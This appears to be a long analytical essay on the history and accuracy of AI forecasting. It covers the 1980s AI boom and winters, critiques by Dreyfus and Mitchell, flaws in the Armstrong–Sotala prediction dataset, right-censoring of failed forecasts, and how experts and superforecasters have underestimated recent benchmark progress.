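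One of the two main US responses was the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium of companies. MCC housed Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to write down everyday knowledge in a form that a computer could reason with. Lenat estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. Haigh writes that Cyc received 400 researchers and more than $500 million, but those figures look more like the staff and budget of MCC as a whole.

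The other was the Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983 at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA promised Congress direct military applications, and chose a self-driving vehicle as one test. Its planners assumed that existing methods for vision, language and expert reasoning basically needed only better hardware to work on a large scale. DARPA gave up on the vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money towards numerical supercomputing, though its speech-recognition work had gone well.

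Some researchers foresaw the collapse. At the 1984 American AI conference, the Yale professor Drew McDermott opened a panel by describing a worst case for five years ahead. The vehicles would fail, and Strategic Computing would fail as a result. The Fifth Generation project would lead nowhere, and Japan would immediately abandon computing. Every start-up would fail, nobody could get money for AI, and researchers would rename their projects. He said some people called this an "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating.

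McDermott considered the scenario unlikely and gave no probability, so it can't be given a Brier score. It was still far more specific than most AI forecasts, and much of it came true within the five years or soon after. DARPA dropped the vehicle, sales at the start-ups slumped, grants became harder to win, and programmers began to call rule-based software "business logic". Haigh's claim that events followed the description exactly is too generous, because Japan did not abandon computing and universities went on teaching AI. The panel also shows that experts are not always too optimistic. McDermott and his colleagues remembered the 1960s and judged the boom better than the investors did.

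### One winter or two

Historians agree that AI went through a winter from the late 1980s. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. They disagree about whether there was an earlier winter in the 1970s. Historians usually date it to between about 1974 and 1980, and blame Lighthill's report and cuts at DARPA. In his 2009 history, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson instead described roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes". He agreed that basic research had difficulties, but thought the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up.

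Haigh denies that there was a first winter. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Its membership therefore grew by about 19% a year before the supposed winter and 23% a year during it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also searched Google's database of digitized books and found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s.

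He has a plausible explanation for why people remember an AI winter. During the 1960s, most American funding for AI came from DARPA (then called ARPA) and went to a few laboratories, mainly at MIT and Stanford, with little competition and no fixed deliverables. In 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding research without a direct military purpose. This hurt these laboratories most, and their researchers later wrote the memoirs and gave the keynote speeches.

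But joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory, so SIGART could have grown while research funding shrank. Data on funding over the 1970s would settle the matter, but Haigh does not provide any. Computer science was also expanding quickly. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject in one year at the start of the 1970s and 15,121 ten years later. Much of SIGART's growth may have come from this larger pool of young computer scientists.

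Still, the membership figures are hard to reconcile with a general collapse of interest. Most likely, a few famous laboratories lost funding that had been easy to get, while the field around them grew. If so, people who expect the present boom to end in a winter have one clear precedent instead of two, which is weak support for a general rule.

### What the 1980s boom promised

Muehlhauser thinks the 1980s boom was mostly not about human-level AI, which would make the number of precedents matter less. He argues that investors were excited by narrow programs that could make money, and that researchers had learned from the 1960s to avoid predicting dates for anything more ambitious. A search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz. Both based their forecasts on trends in computing power, and neither seems to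 have been influenced by the excitement over expert systems.

Journalism from the time mostly fits this reading. The 1982 Fortune article on the first-step fallacy opened with the question of whether AI was close to a breakthrough, but then described how hard it was to make even simple programs work. Patrick Winston, the director of MIT's AI laboratory, worried in the article that "romantic expectations" would lead to disappointment, as they had before. Two years later the magazine reported that Minsky and another researcher, Roger Schank, saw expert systems as largely 20-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

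The government projects fit less well. A ten-year plan for intelligent computers sounds like a forecast of something general by about 1991, although the practical work on chips and interfaces was narrower than the slogan suggested. Cyc is a clearer exception, because Lenat wanted a machine that knew enough to learn the rest from ordinary reading, which would be a long way towards AGI. The search may also have missed forecasts. Muehlhauser warns that the collection's compilers probably found the ones that were easiest for them to find.

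Muehlhauser seems right about the businesses but only partly right about the governments. The failures of the 1980s are therefore mainly evidence against forecasts of what particular methods could do within a few years. They are much weaker evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, because people made so few of them during the boom.

### The lessons, and how they have held up

The best-known early critique was *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. He argued that people understand a situation by noticing what matters in it and by tolerating ambiguity, and that programs that search through explicit options could not reproduce this. Accounts of the report disagree sharply, and some present it as the work of an ill-informed outsider. Muehlhauser read the original expecting to agree with the critical accounts, but concluded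 that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. He adds that he can't know whether Dreyfus would have persuaded him without 50 years of hindsight.

Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", though elsewhere in the report he made clear that he meant a computer programmed with the rule-based methods of the day. That narrower claim has held up well, because the systems that learned to handle ambiguous language and cluttered photographs were neural networks, which did not get their rules from programmers. The broader claim, taken literally, is wrong, since neural networks run on digital computers.

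Claude Shannon put the idea more carefully in 1961, suggesting that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer in which only groups of components, not individual ones, had a simple, describable function. This is a fair description of a neural network, though ordinary computers turned out to be able to simulate one.

Warnings about the "first-step fallacy" have been right in some cases and wrong in others. Dostert committed the fallacy in 1954, when he based a forecast about several languages on six rules. But some early work does lead to the larger goal, as it did in speech recognition. In the 1970s IBM began using large amounts of text to estimate how likely each word was to follow another, and used these estimates to choose between words that sounded alike. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of five thousand, but a mainframe had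 to work overnight on each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, programs based on the same approach were transcribing continuous speech on home computers.

To improve, Dostert's program needed more rules, which people had to write and which interfered with one another as they multiplied. IBM's system needed more text and computation, both of which were getting cheaper. In 1984 a sceptic could still easily have dismissed it as another laboratory toy. The fallacy is therefore a good warning about systems like Dostert's but not about systems like IBM's. Even ALPAC partly recognised this. Pierce warned that small-scale experiments had been "seriously deceptive", and said that researchers could tackle the real problems only with a grammar, dictionary and collection of text above a certain size.

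Researchers also drew wrong conclusions from their failures. One was that a machine needs an enormous amount of background knowledge before it can handle language, and that people would have to write it down. Victor Yngve, who led machine translation research at MIT, said in 1964 that adequate translation would have to wait until a machine could "understand" the text. Cyc came from the same belief. IBM's team instead let its models pick up patterns from text. Its director, Fred Jelinek, joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. Handling language may well take background knowledge, but people did not have to write it down.

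A worse mistake was to dismiss neural networks. In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could recognize only a limited range of patterns, and funding dried up. A leading textbook in 1983 had two sentences on networks that began with random connections, which said that none had succeeded and that the book would not discuss them further. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train networks with several layers, which did not have the limits Minsky and Papert had found. According to Haigh, much of the revival took place outside mainstream AI, among psychologists, engineers and physicists. Anyone who used the AI textbooks of 1983 to forecast the next forty years would have ruled out the approach that succeeded.

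The most systematic recent list of lessons comes from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) she blames the field's repeated overconfidence on four fallacies:

1. Progress on narrow tasks is progress towards general intelligence.
2. What is easy for people will be easy for machines, and what is hard for people will be hard for machines.
3. Words such as "learn" and "understand", applied to programs or tests, describe what the machine is really doing.
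4. Intelligence is all in the brain, so that a machine could have it without anything like a body.

Later progress has weakened the first of these the most. It describes chess programs well, because their skill did not extend beyond chess. It fits large language models less well, because they are trained on the seemingly very narrow task of predicting the next piece of text but can also translate, summarize and write computer programs. Mitchell can reply that handling a wide range of tasks still isn't general intelligence, but a forecaster who refused to extrapolate from text prediction in 2021 would have been badly surprised.

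The warning about the second fallacy is still useful. Programs could prove theorems in the 1950s, decades before they could reliably recognize a cat, and writing an essay turned out to be easier to automate than most housework. But forecasters can't use the warning to estimate how long the seemingly easy tasks will take, and machines have since become good at recognizing speech and images.

The third is a warning about how people describe results. It applies to Dostert's "meaning conversion" and still applies when someone infers from an exam score that a model has a lawyer's abilities. It doesn't help predict how quickly the results themselves will improve.

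The fourth is unresolved. Language models have learned to do a great deal without a body, which counts against the view that ordinary language depends on physical experience. But they learned from text written by people with bodies, and a body would probably matter most for work in the physical world.

### Comparing the present boom with earlier ones

Haigh's history ends with *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), which compares the old and new booms. He finds that both involved hype, demand for the fastest computers and a loose connection between the technology and human thought. The differences he lists are at least as important. Twentieth-century AI was mostly academic, depended on governments and rarely worked outside the laboratory. Current AI is mostly commercial, depends on investors and is widely used on the big technology companies' platforms.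 He also says that neural networks exceeded expectations in one application after another during the 2010s, after half a century in which the main theme had been disappointment.

These differences make it hard to predict another winter from the last one. In the 1980s, DARPA could badly damage the field by changing its priorities. No single sponsor has that power over a commercial industry with paying customers, though investors can all lose confidence at once. At the time of writing, Haigh thought that few if any companies had shown major cost savings from generative AI, and that faith in the coming of AGI was driving the investment. The expert-systems market collapsed despite better evidence of savings, the $40 million a year that DEC saved with R1.

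Haigh also doubts that language models will lead to AGI, and tested ChatGPT on altered versions of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to win a car. The host opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. ChatGPT explained this correctly, but when Haigh changed the question so that the host revealed the car, it still recommended switching to the other closed door. He concluded that it was repeating a familiar answer without reasoning about it. That was a reasonable inference in 2024 about the model he used, but models have since improved so much at mathematics and logic that the test is poor evidence about what they can do in 2026.

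The financial part of Haigh's comparison doesn't depend on the test, because he expects investors to be disappointed even if the technology lives up to its promise. He thinks this is what usually happens to people who buy into the most fashionable industry. American railways transformed the country in the late nineteenth century, but overexcited European investors paid for far too much track. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. The internet became as important as Cisco's investors had hoped, and the company's sales and profits are now higher than they were then, but it had fallen out of the top 50 by the time Haigh was writing. A crash in AI shares would therefore show that investors had paid too much, but not, by itself, that the forecasts of what AI could do were wrong.

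## The view that the collected predictions prove little

The founders' forecasts and the booms that followed are a handful of cases, and people remember them partly because they went so badly. A fairer test is to collect every dated prediction of human-level AI that anyone can find and look for patterns. Two researchers published such a test in 2012. They reported that the predicted dates were most often about twenty years away and that experts and amateurs gave much the same dates, but the comparison of experts with amateurs depended on a misread spreadsheet. The collection also has deeper problems as evidence about forecasters' skill. It probably contains too many optimists, and most of its dates are still in the future.

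### Ninety-five dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled the collection for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

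Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year so that he could compare them. He took the midpoint when a prediction gave a range, and the stated year when it gave a year with a 50% chance. He counted a survey as one prediction and used the median respondent's date. If somebody had predicted only a lesser machine, or one far beyond human ability, he used that date without adjusting it.

These rules can greatly affect the recorded date. Good's "c. 1994 ± 10" becomes 1994, but McCarthy's 1977 estimate of "five to 500 years" would become 2229. "Within thirty years" could be a range or a final date, so Armstrong had to decide from the context. AI Impacts, a research project on human-level AI, later recoded the statements for its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, looking for the date from which each person implied that AI was more likely than not. The median date was 2037, compared with 2030 under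 Armstrong's rules.

The experts disagreed widely. Armstrong and Sotala found that gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and seven of the 95 dates lay beyond 2100. The most popular dates were 16 to 25 years ahead, chosen by 21 of the 62 experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-experts (39%). Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and those forecasters had looked about as far ahead as everyone else. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise seemed to add nothing, and that recent predictions might well contain the same errors as the failed ones.

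Research on expertise had led them to expect something like this. People learn to judge well when they face the same task repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts that human-level AI will arrive in 2040 gets no such feedback and has no earlier arrivals to practise on.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", which mostly takes time and money, from "insight". Project managers can estimate grind fairly well, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will prove a famous conjecture. Forecasters who expect AI to arrive once computers match the brain's speed are treating the whole problem as grind. They may be right, but Armstrong and Sotala complained that forecasters often assumed this without showing that AI needed no new insight.

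### A lifetime, or twenty years

The Maes-Garreau law was one of two theories about the psychology of forecasters that were popular at the time. According to this law, people predict that AI will arrive just within their own lifetime, in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine Wired, named it in 2007 after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate life expectancy for the people who made 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the person's expected death. That is close to the 17% that would have landed in this ten-year window by chance if the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around each person's expected death.

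AI Impacts tested the Maes-Garreau law in another way. If the law held, older people would predict an earlier arrival of AI, because they have fewer years left. The correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted number of years to AI was −0.017, practically zero, so these data don't support the law.

The other theory is that people always predict AI will arrive in about twenty years, because that is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important and late enough that the researcher will have retired before anyone checks. The cluster of predictions at 16 to 25 years fits this theory, but Armstrong and Sotala called it weak evidence, and two-thirds of the people they counted as experts gave predictions outside that range.

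AI Impacts found that forecasters before and after 2000 predicted advanced AI about the same number of years ahead. If they had all predicted the same fixed date, the time remaining would have shrunk by a year every year. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which left little time for a decrease to appear, so the finding may not mean that forecasters learned little as the years passed.

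Predictions that keep putting advanced AI the same number of years away need not be a sign of bias, either. Suppose someone thinks that the crucial discovery has a 3.4% chance of being made in any given year. The chance that it comes within twenty years is then about 50%, and if it isn't made this year, the chance that it comes within the following twenty years will still be about 50%. This person will reasonably say "twenty years" every year until the discovery comes. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) finds weak evidence that predictions cluster around twenty years and little evidence that bias causes the cluster.

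### The misread column

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found a mistake that undermined the claim about experts. The published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. It did have one for how each person had arrived at a date, with entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The last label seems to have covered both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Sixty-two predictions had this label, the same as the number of "experts" in the paper, and the remaining 33 matched the number of "non-experts". Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

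They had therefore compared people who relied on expert intuition with people who gave some other basis for their dates. The non-experts included Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, who both worked on AI, while the experts included Brad Darrach, a Life journalist. Good, Moravec and three others appeared in both groups because they had given reasons on one occasion and not on another. Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, but she thought the groups were too muddled to show much about expertise.

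Armstrong then redid the count with four groups that AI Impacts had defined. "AGI researchers" are people who work directly on general AI, while most AI researchers work on narrower problems.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

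These percentages come from tiny samples, but the groups look quite different, so there is no longer good reason to call experts and outsiders indistinguishable. The cluster is still there, but it is weaker. Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", but this window is about 50% wider than the original, and only about a quarter of the AI researchers chose a date inside it. The argument about feedback is unaffected because it did not depend on the spreadsheet.

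The correction shows only that experts' dates differ from other people's, not that experts are good at predicting AI, and nobody can yet say whose dates are closest. Among predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts found a median of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for "others", a group of only six people.

The wide disagreement among experts also still counts against the predictions, but less than it seems to. If one expert predicts that advanced AI will arrive in 2030 and another says 2100, at least one of them is badly wrong, but AI Impacts points out that the experts may still be informative as a group.

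### Whose predictions the collection contains

AI Impacts cut the 95 predictions to 65. It removed survey results, duplicates, entries that were not about general AI, and repeat predictions that the same person had made within ten years, and added a few that Wang and Potter had missed. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) cites an AI Impacts estimate of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI by 2018, of varying quality, so the 65 are a small sample, only about 5% of the total.

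The predictions also come from a small circle of people. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 predictions and found that 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. These three groups account for 46 predictions, or 71%, which matches his figure of about 70%. He puts the number of other forecasts at 29, but that would bring the total to 75, so he probably meant 19.

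The futurists knew one another from mailing lists about the future of technology. Kruel's interviewees were more varied, and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. But most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website MIRI had created, and one of the futurists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was a founder of MIRI. So the people searching for predictions on MIRI's behalf found many of them in MIRI's own circles. Muehlhauser found several forecasts they had missed, and he suspects that people with contacts in machine learning might have found a fairly different set.

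A collection of published predictions is also likely to favour optimists, because they have more reason to publish a date. AI Impacts tried to measure this by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people. In three of seven comparisons the survey gave a later median, by 7, 11 and 23 years. In one it was two years earlier, and in the other three it fell within the expected range. AI Impacts put the typical difference at about a decade, which seems fair as a rough guess. It also guessed that groups selected for optimism, such as people who chose to work on AI because they thought it would succeed, give medians around two decades too early. A survey can reduce the bias from who publishes but not the bias from who enters the field, and it can add another if pessimists don't reply. For this reason, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked for uneven participation when they surveyed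 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

Collections of dated predictions leave out people who think AI will never arrive, because they have no date to give. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop. The poll asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said it would take more than 50 years and another 50 said "never". The question set a very high standard, which may explain some of the pessimism. Still, a collection of dated predictions would have left out at least the 41% who said "never".

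### The 1972 survey

The best check on the early public predictions is a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, which Donald Michie published the following year. It asked how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of a human adult. The respondents did not have to seek publicity to take part, but they worked in or near AI. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* warns that Michie explained little about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

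This table uses Muehlhauser's percentages, which add up to 101 because of rounding.

| Answer in 1972 | Share | Date implied | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 | Wrong, too early |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992–2022 | Wrong, too early |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 | Right that it would not come by 2022 |

About three-fifths of the respondents were therefore too optimistic. The rest answered "more than 50 years" and were right, since human-level AI had not arrived by 2022. They deserve some credit, but their answer has no upper limit, so it would be just as correct if human-level AI took another thousand years.

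The middle group's answers are a little uncertain, because the original graph has points only at 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. People who expected AI in 35 years and people who expected it in 55 may both have had to choose 50.

Later readers also disagree slightly about the numbers. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a note that Armstrong posted on Sotala's behalf, gives the points on the graph as 0, 1, 16, 20 and 26 people, a total of 63. Müller and Bostrom read them as 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25 and labelled them as percentages. Those figures add up to 62, so they are much more likely to be numbers of people. The difference between 62 and 63 hardly matters, but someone who took the percentage labels literally would think that only 18% of respondents expected AI within 20 years.

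The 1972 survey makes early researchers look much less rash than the collection does. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, found only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the collection. Armstrong's rules counted the survey's 63 respondents as a single prediction, with the same weight as Darrach's magazine article, though the survey was accidentally entered twice. The median respondent expected AI to take 50 years, while most later surveys gave medians of 30 to 40 years, so computer scientists in 1972 were, if anything, less optimistic than later respondents.

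In January 2015, Grace could also say that almost three-quarters of the answers had not yet proved wrong, but that share fell to about two-fifths when the 50-year deadline passed in 2022. The typical respondent was too optimistic, though so far by only a few years, compared with 46 years for Simon's 1960 forecast.

### Why every forecast that has come due was too early

People who distrust AI forecasts often say that every past prediction of human-level AI has failed. This is true of every prediction whose deadline has passed, but it would be true even if the forecasters as a group had been excellent.

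Suppose that human-level AI arrives in 2050, and that eleven people made forecasts in 2000, spaced five years apart from 2025 to 2075. Their average is exactly right. By the end of 2040, four of the deadlines have passed, and all four forecasts were too early. The other seven can't be judged yet.

| Checked at the end of | Forecasts that can be judged | Too early | Right | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
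| 2030 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2040 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2049 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2050 | 11 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Statisticians call this problem right-censoring, because the missing results are on the right-hand side of a timeline. Until advanced AI arrives, nobody can know that a forecast was too late, so the only failures on record are forecasts that were too early. Once it arrives, all the remaining forecasts can be judged.

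Chess shows how a record of failed predictions can mislead. At the end of 1996, anyone could have said that every forecast of a computer chess champion whose deadline had passed had failed, starting with Simon and Newell's. But the trend line in Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook correctly pointed to 1997.

The failure rate among past deadlines therefore can't distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. A second group of eleven, with each forecast twenty years earlier (2005 to 2055), would also have a 100% failure rate at the end of 2040. But eight of its eleven deadlines would have passed, compared with four in the first group. Once more than half of a group's deadlines have passed without the event, its median forecast was too early.

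This test needs a full list of the group's expectations, including those of people who expected a long wait. The 1972 survey comes close to this, and its median prediction has failed. The collected predictions don't come close because of how people found them. Their median date, according to AI Impacts, is also 2037, so we can't yet tell whether they were too early as a group.

Right-censoring does not excuse the forecasts that have already failed. Simon's prediction of 1980 and Good's of 1978 were wrong whatever happens next, and their errors grow every year that human-level AI does not arrive. Right-censoring also does not explain why the earliest forecasters expected AI so soon. All six predictions from before 1980 in AI Impacts' version of the collection predicted AI in less than 30 years, the median for the whole collection. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all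 six would do so only 1.6% of the time. The early forecasters who went public were probably unusually optimistic.

A sceptic can avoid the censoring problem by looking only at short forecasts that are old enough to judge. Everyone who predicted before 2006 that human-level AI would arrive within twenty years was wrong, at least on the usual view that it hasn't arrived. These forecasts span about half a century, but they are weaker evidence against the next prediction of "twenty years" than their number suggests, because they did not fail independently. They all failed because there was no such machine by the end of 2025. If one appears in 2030, everyone who said "within twenty years" from 2010 onwards will have been right.

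## The view that forecasters now expect progress too slowly

Forecasts with short deadlines mostly avoid the problem of right-censoring, because a forecast of next year's best score on a test can soon prove too low as well as too high. Forecasters have made many such predictions since 2021, and they have usually expected too little progress on tests of language, mathematics and programming. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, claims that AI's abilities have consistently surprised experts for more than ten years. If so, forecasters now make the opposite error to the founders, and today's dates for human-level AI are more likely to be too late than too early. "Consistently" is too strong, because researchers' forecasts from 2016 held up well for several years, but the evidence from 2021 onwards is harder to dismiss.

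### Forecasts of test scores

Much of this evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects, and random guessing scores about 25%. MATH consists of problems from contests for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States, and the solver must produce the answer rather than choose one. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on it. When MATH came out in January 2021, the best model scored about 7%, and its creators wrote that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew. They thought that if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms.

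In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters on the site Hypermind predicted the best scores AI systems would achieve a year later. The blog Planned Obsolescence compares their forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | About 7% | About 13% | 50% |

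The superforecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20% on MATH. Steinhardt wrote at the time that they expected faster progress on MATH than he did, and his impression was that most of his colleagues expected even slower progress than he did.

A year later he did much better. He forecast a range of possible scores for July 2023, with probabilities. The true result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so he had been slightly too optimistic about MATH and slightly too pessimistic about MMLU. These are only two forecasts by one person, but they suggest that a researcher who had just been badly surprised could correct the error. The forecasters in Steinhardt's follow-up contest, however, underestimated progress again, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

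### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, because they wanted to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

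By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY is a benchmark of questions about long passages, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students.

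| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a score of (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84. Both are close to the worst possible score. The logarithmic score separates the two groups more clearly, with a penalty of about 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts, because the experts gave the result almost four times as much probability.

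A single surprise would be weak evidence that forecasters expect progress too slowly. The four together are stronger evidence, but much weaker than four unrelated surprises would be, because they share a cause: language models improved faster than expected, which raised the scores on all four. Treating the outcomes as unrelated gives a chance of all four happening of about 1 in 32,000 from the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 from the experts', and both figures are therefore too low.

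The participants expected far more progress in climate technology than occurred, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about their own subject, in which case the AI experts' better result was partly luck.

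Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but even the medians did not beat extending the trend. The institute explains that many questions favoured simple methods because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The result therefore supports extending trends in AI less strongly than it first appears to.

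The organisers had also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust. They compared people's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various catastrophes by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The tournament therefore gives no reason to put more trust in what people who expected rapid progress on MATH predict about AI by the end of the century.

The tournament's experts and superforecasters both expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million. Soon afterwards, in 2023, Planned Obsolescence called this a massive underestimate and expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader of the tournament's full report found that the experts had started out much higher than the superforecasters and came down after discussing the forecast with them. Persuasion seems to have made the experts' forecast worse in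 this case.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent writers on AI risk, had already disagreed in public about the Olympiad. In a LessWrong exchange in late 2021, which they clarified early the next year, they looked for an event that their views of AI would lead them to predict differently. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, expected fairly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps. Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold by the 2025 contest below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

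If their limits are treated as exact figures, Yudkowsky's Brier score is about 0.71 and Christiano's about 0.85, so Yudkowsky did better (lower is better). But neither had said that gold was likely, and Christiano's figure was close to the 8.6% that the tournament's experts gave a few months later. For someone who had thought the two views equally plausible, the result makes Yudkowsky's about twice as likely as Christiano's, which is a modest shift based on a single contest.

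### What AI researchers expected

Tournaments attract people who enjoy forecasting, so the best source for the opinions of ordinary AI researchers is a series of surveys that Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She defends their methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The first survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Its 352 respondents had all published at one of two leading conferences.

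The 2016 answers held up well. Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared them with events up to June 2023. The median respondent had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023 and to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2019, and Alexander judged that both happened on time. Six milestones had arrived early, and he counted six as late or overdue, though the dates in his table suggest slightly more than six were. Only one error fell outside the respondents' 90% range. They had been nearly certain that AI would have beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by then, but it had not.

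Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, gave the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. Levermore also tested whether the respondents had generally expected progress too soon or too late. Their score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected every milestone sooner by the same factor. Levermore judged that they had expected nine milestones by March 2023 and that ten had happened.

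So the researchers of 2016 did not underestimate progress overall, but Planned Obsolescence points out that they misjudged particular areas. Language and programming advanced faster than they expected, while robotics and game-playing advanced more slowly.

In the summer of 2022 Grace asked the same questions again. Only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents had taken part before. Within a year, nine milestones had arrived earlier than the new median forecasts. Five of them arrived with ChatGPT, about three months after the survey, although respondents had expected them to take four to ten years. Three others had happened before the survey began. For example, respondents predicted 2027 for poker, but a program called Pluribus had beaten champion players in 2019.

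Alexander adds that no milestone arrived on time or late, but a check in June 2023 could only find early arrivals, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 (for Angry Birds). A fairer test is to count the milestones that arrived when respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. If the respondents' probabilities had been right, there should have been at most about three of these among the 32 milestones, but there were eight. Excluding the three milestones that respondents had overlooked, there were still at least five among the remaining 29. The 2022 respondents probably did expect progress too slowly, but by less than "nine early, none late" implies.

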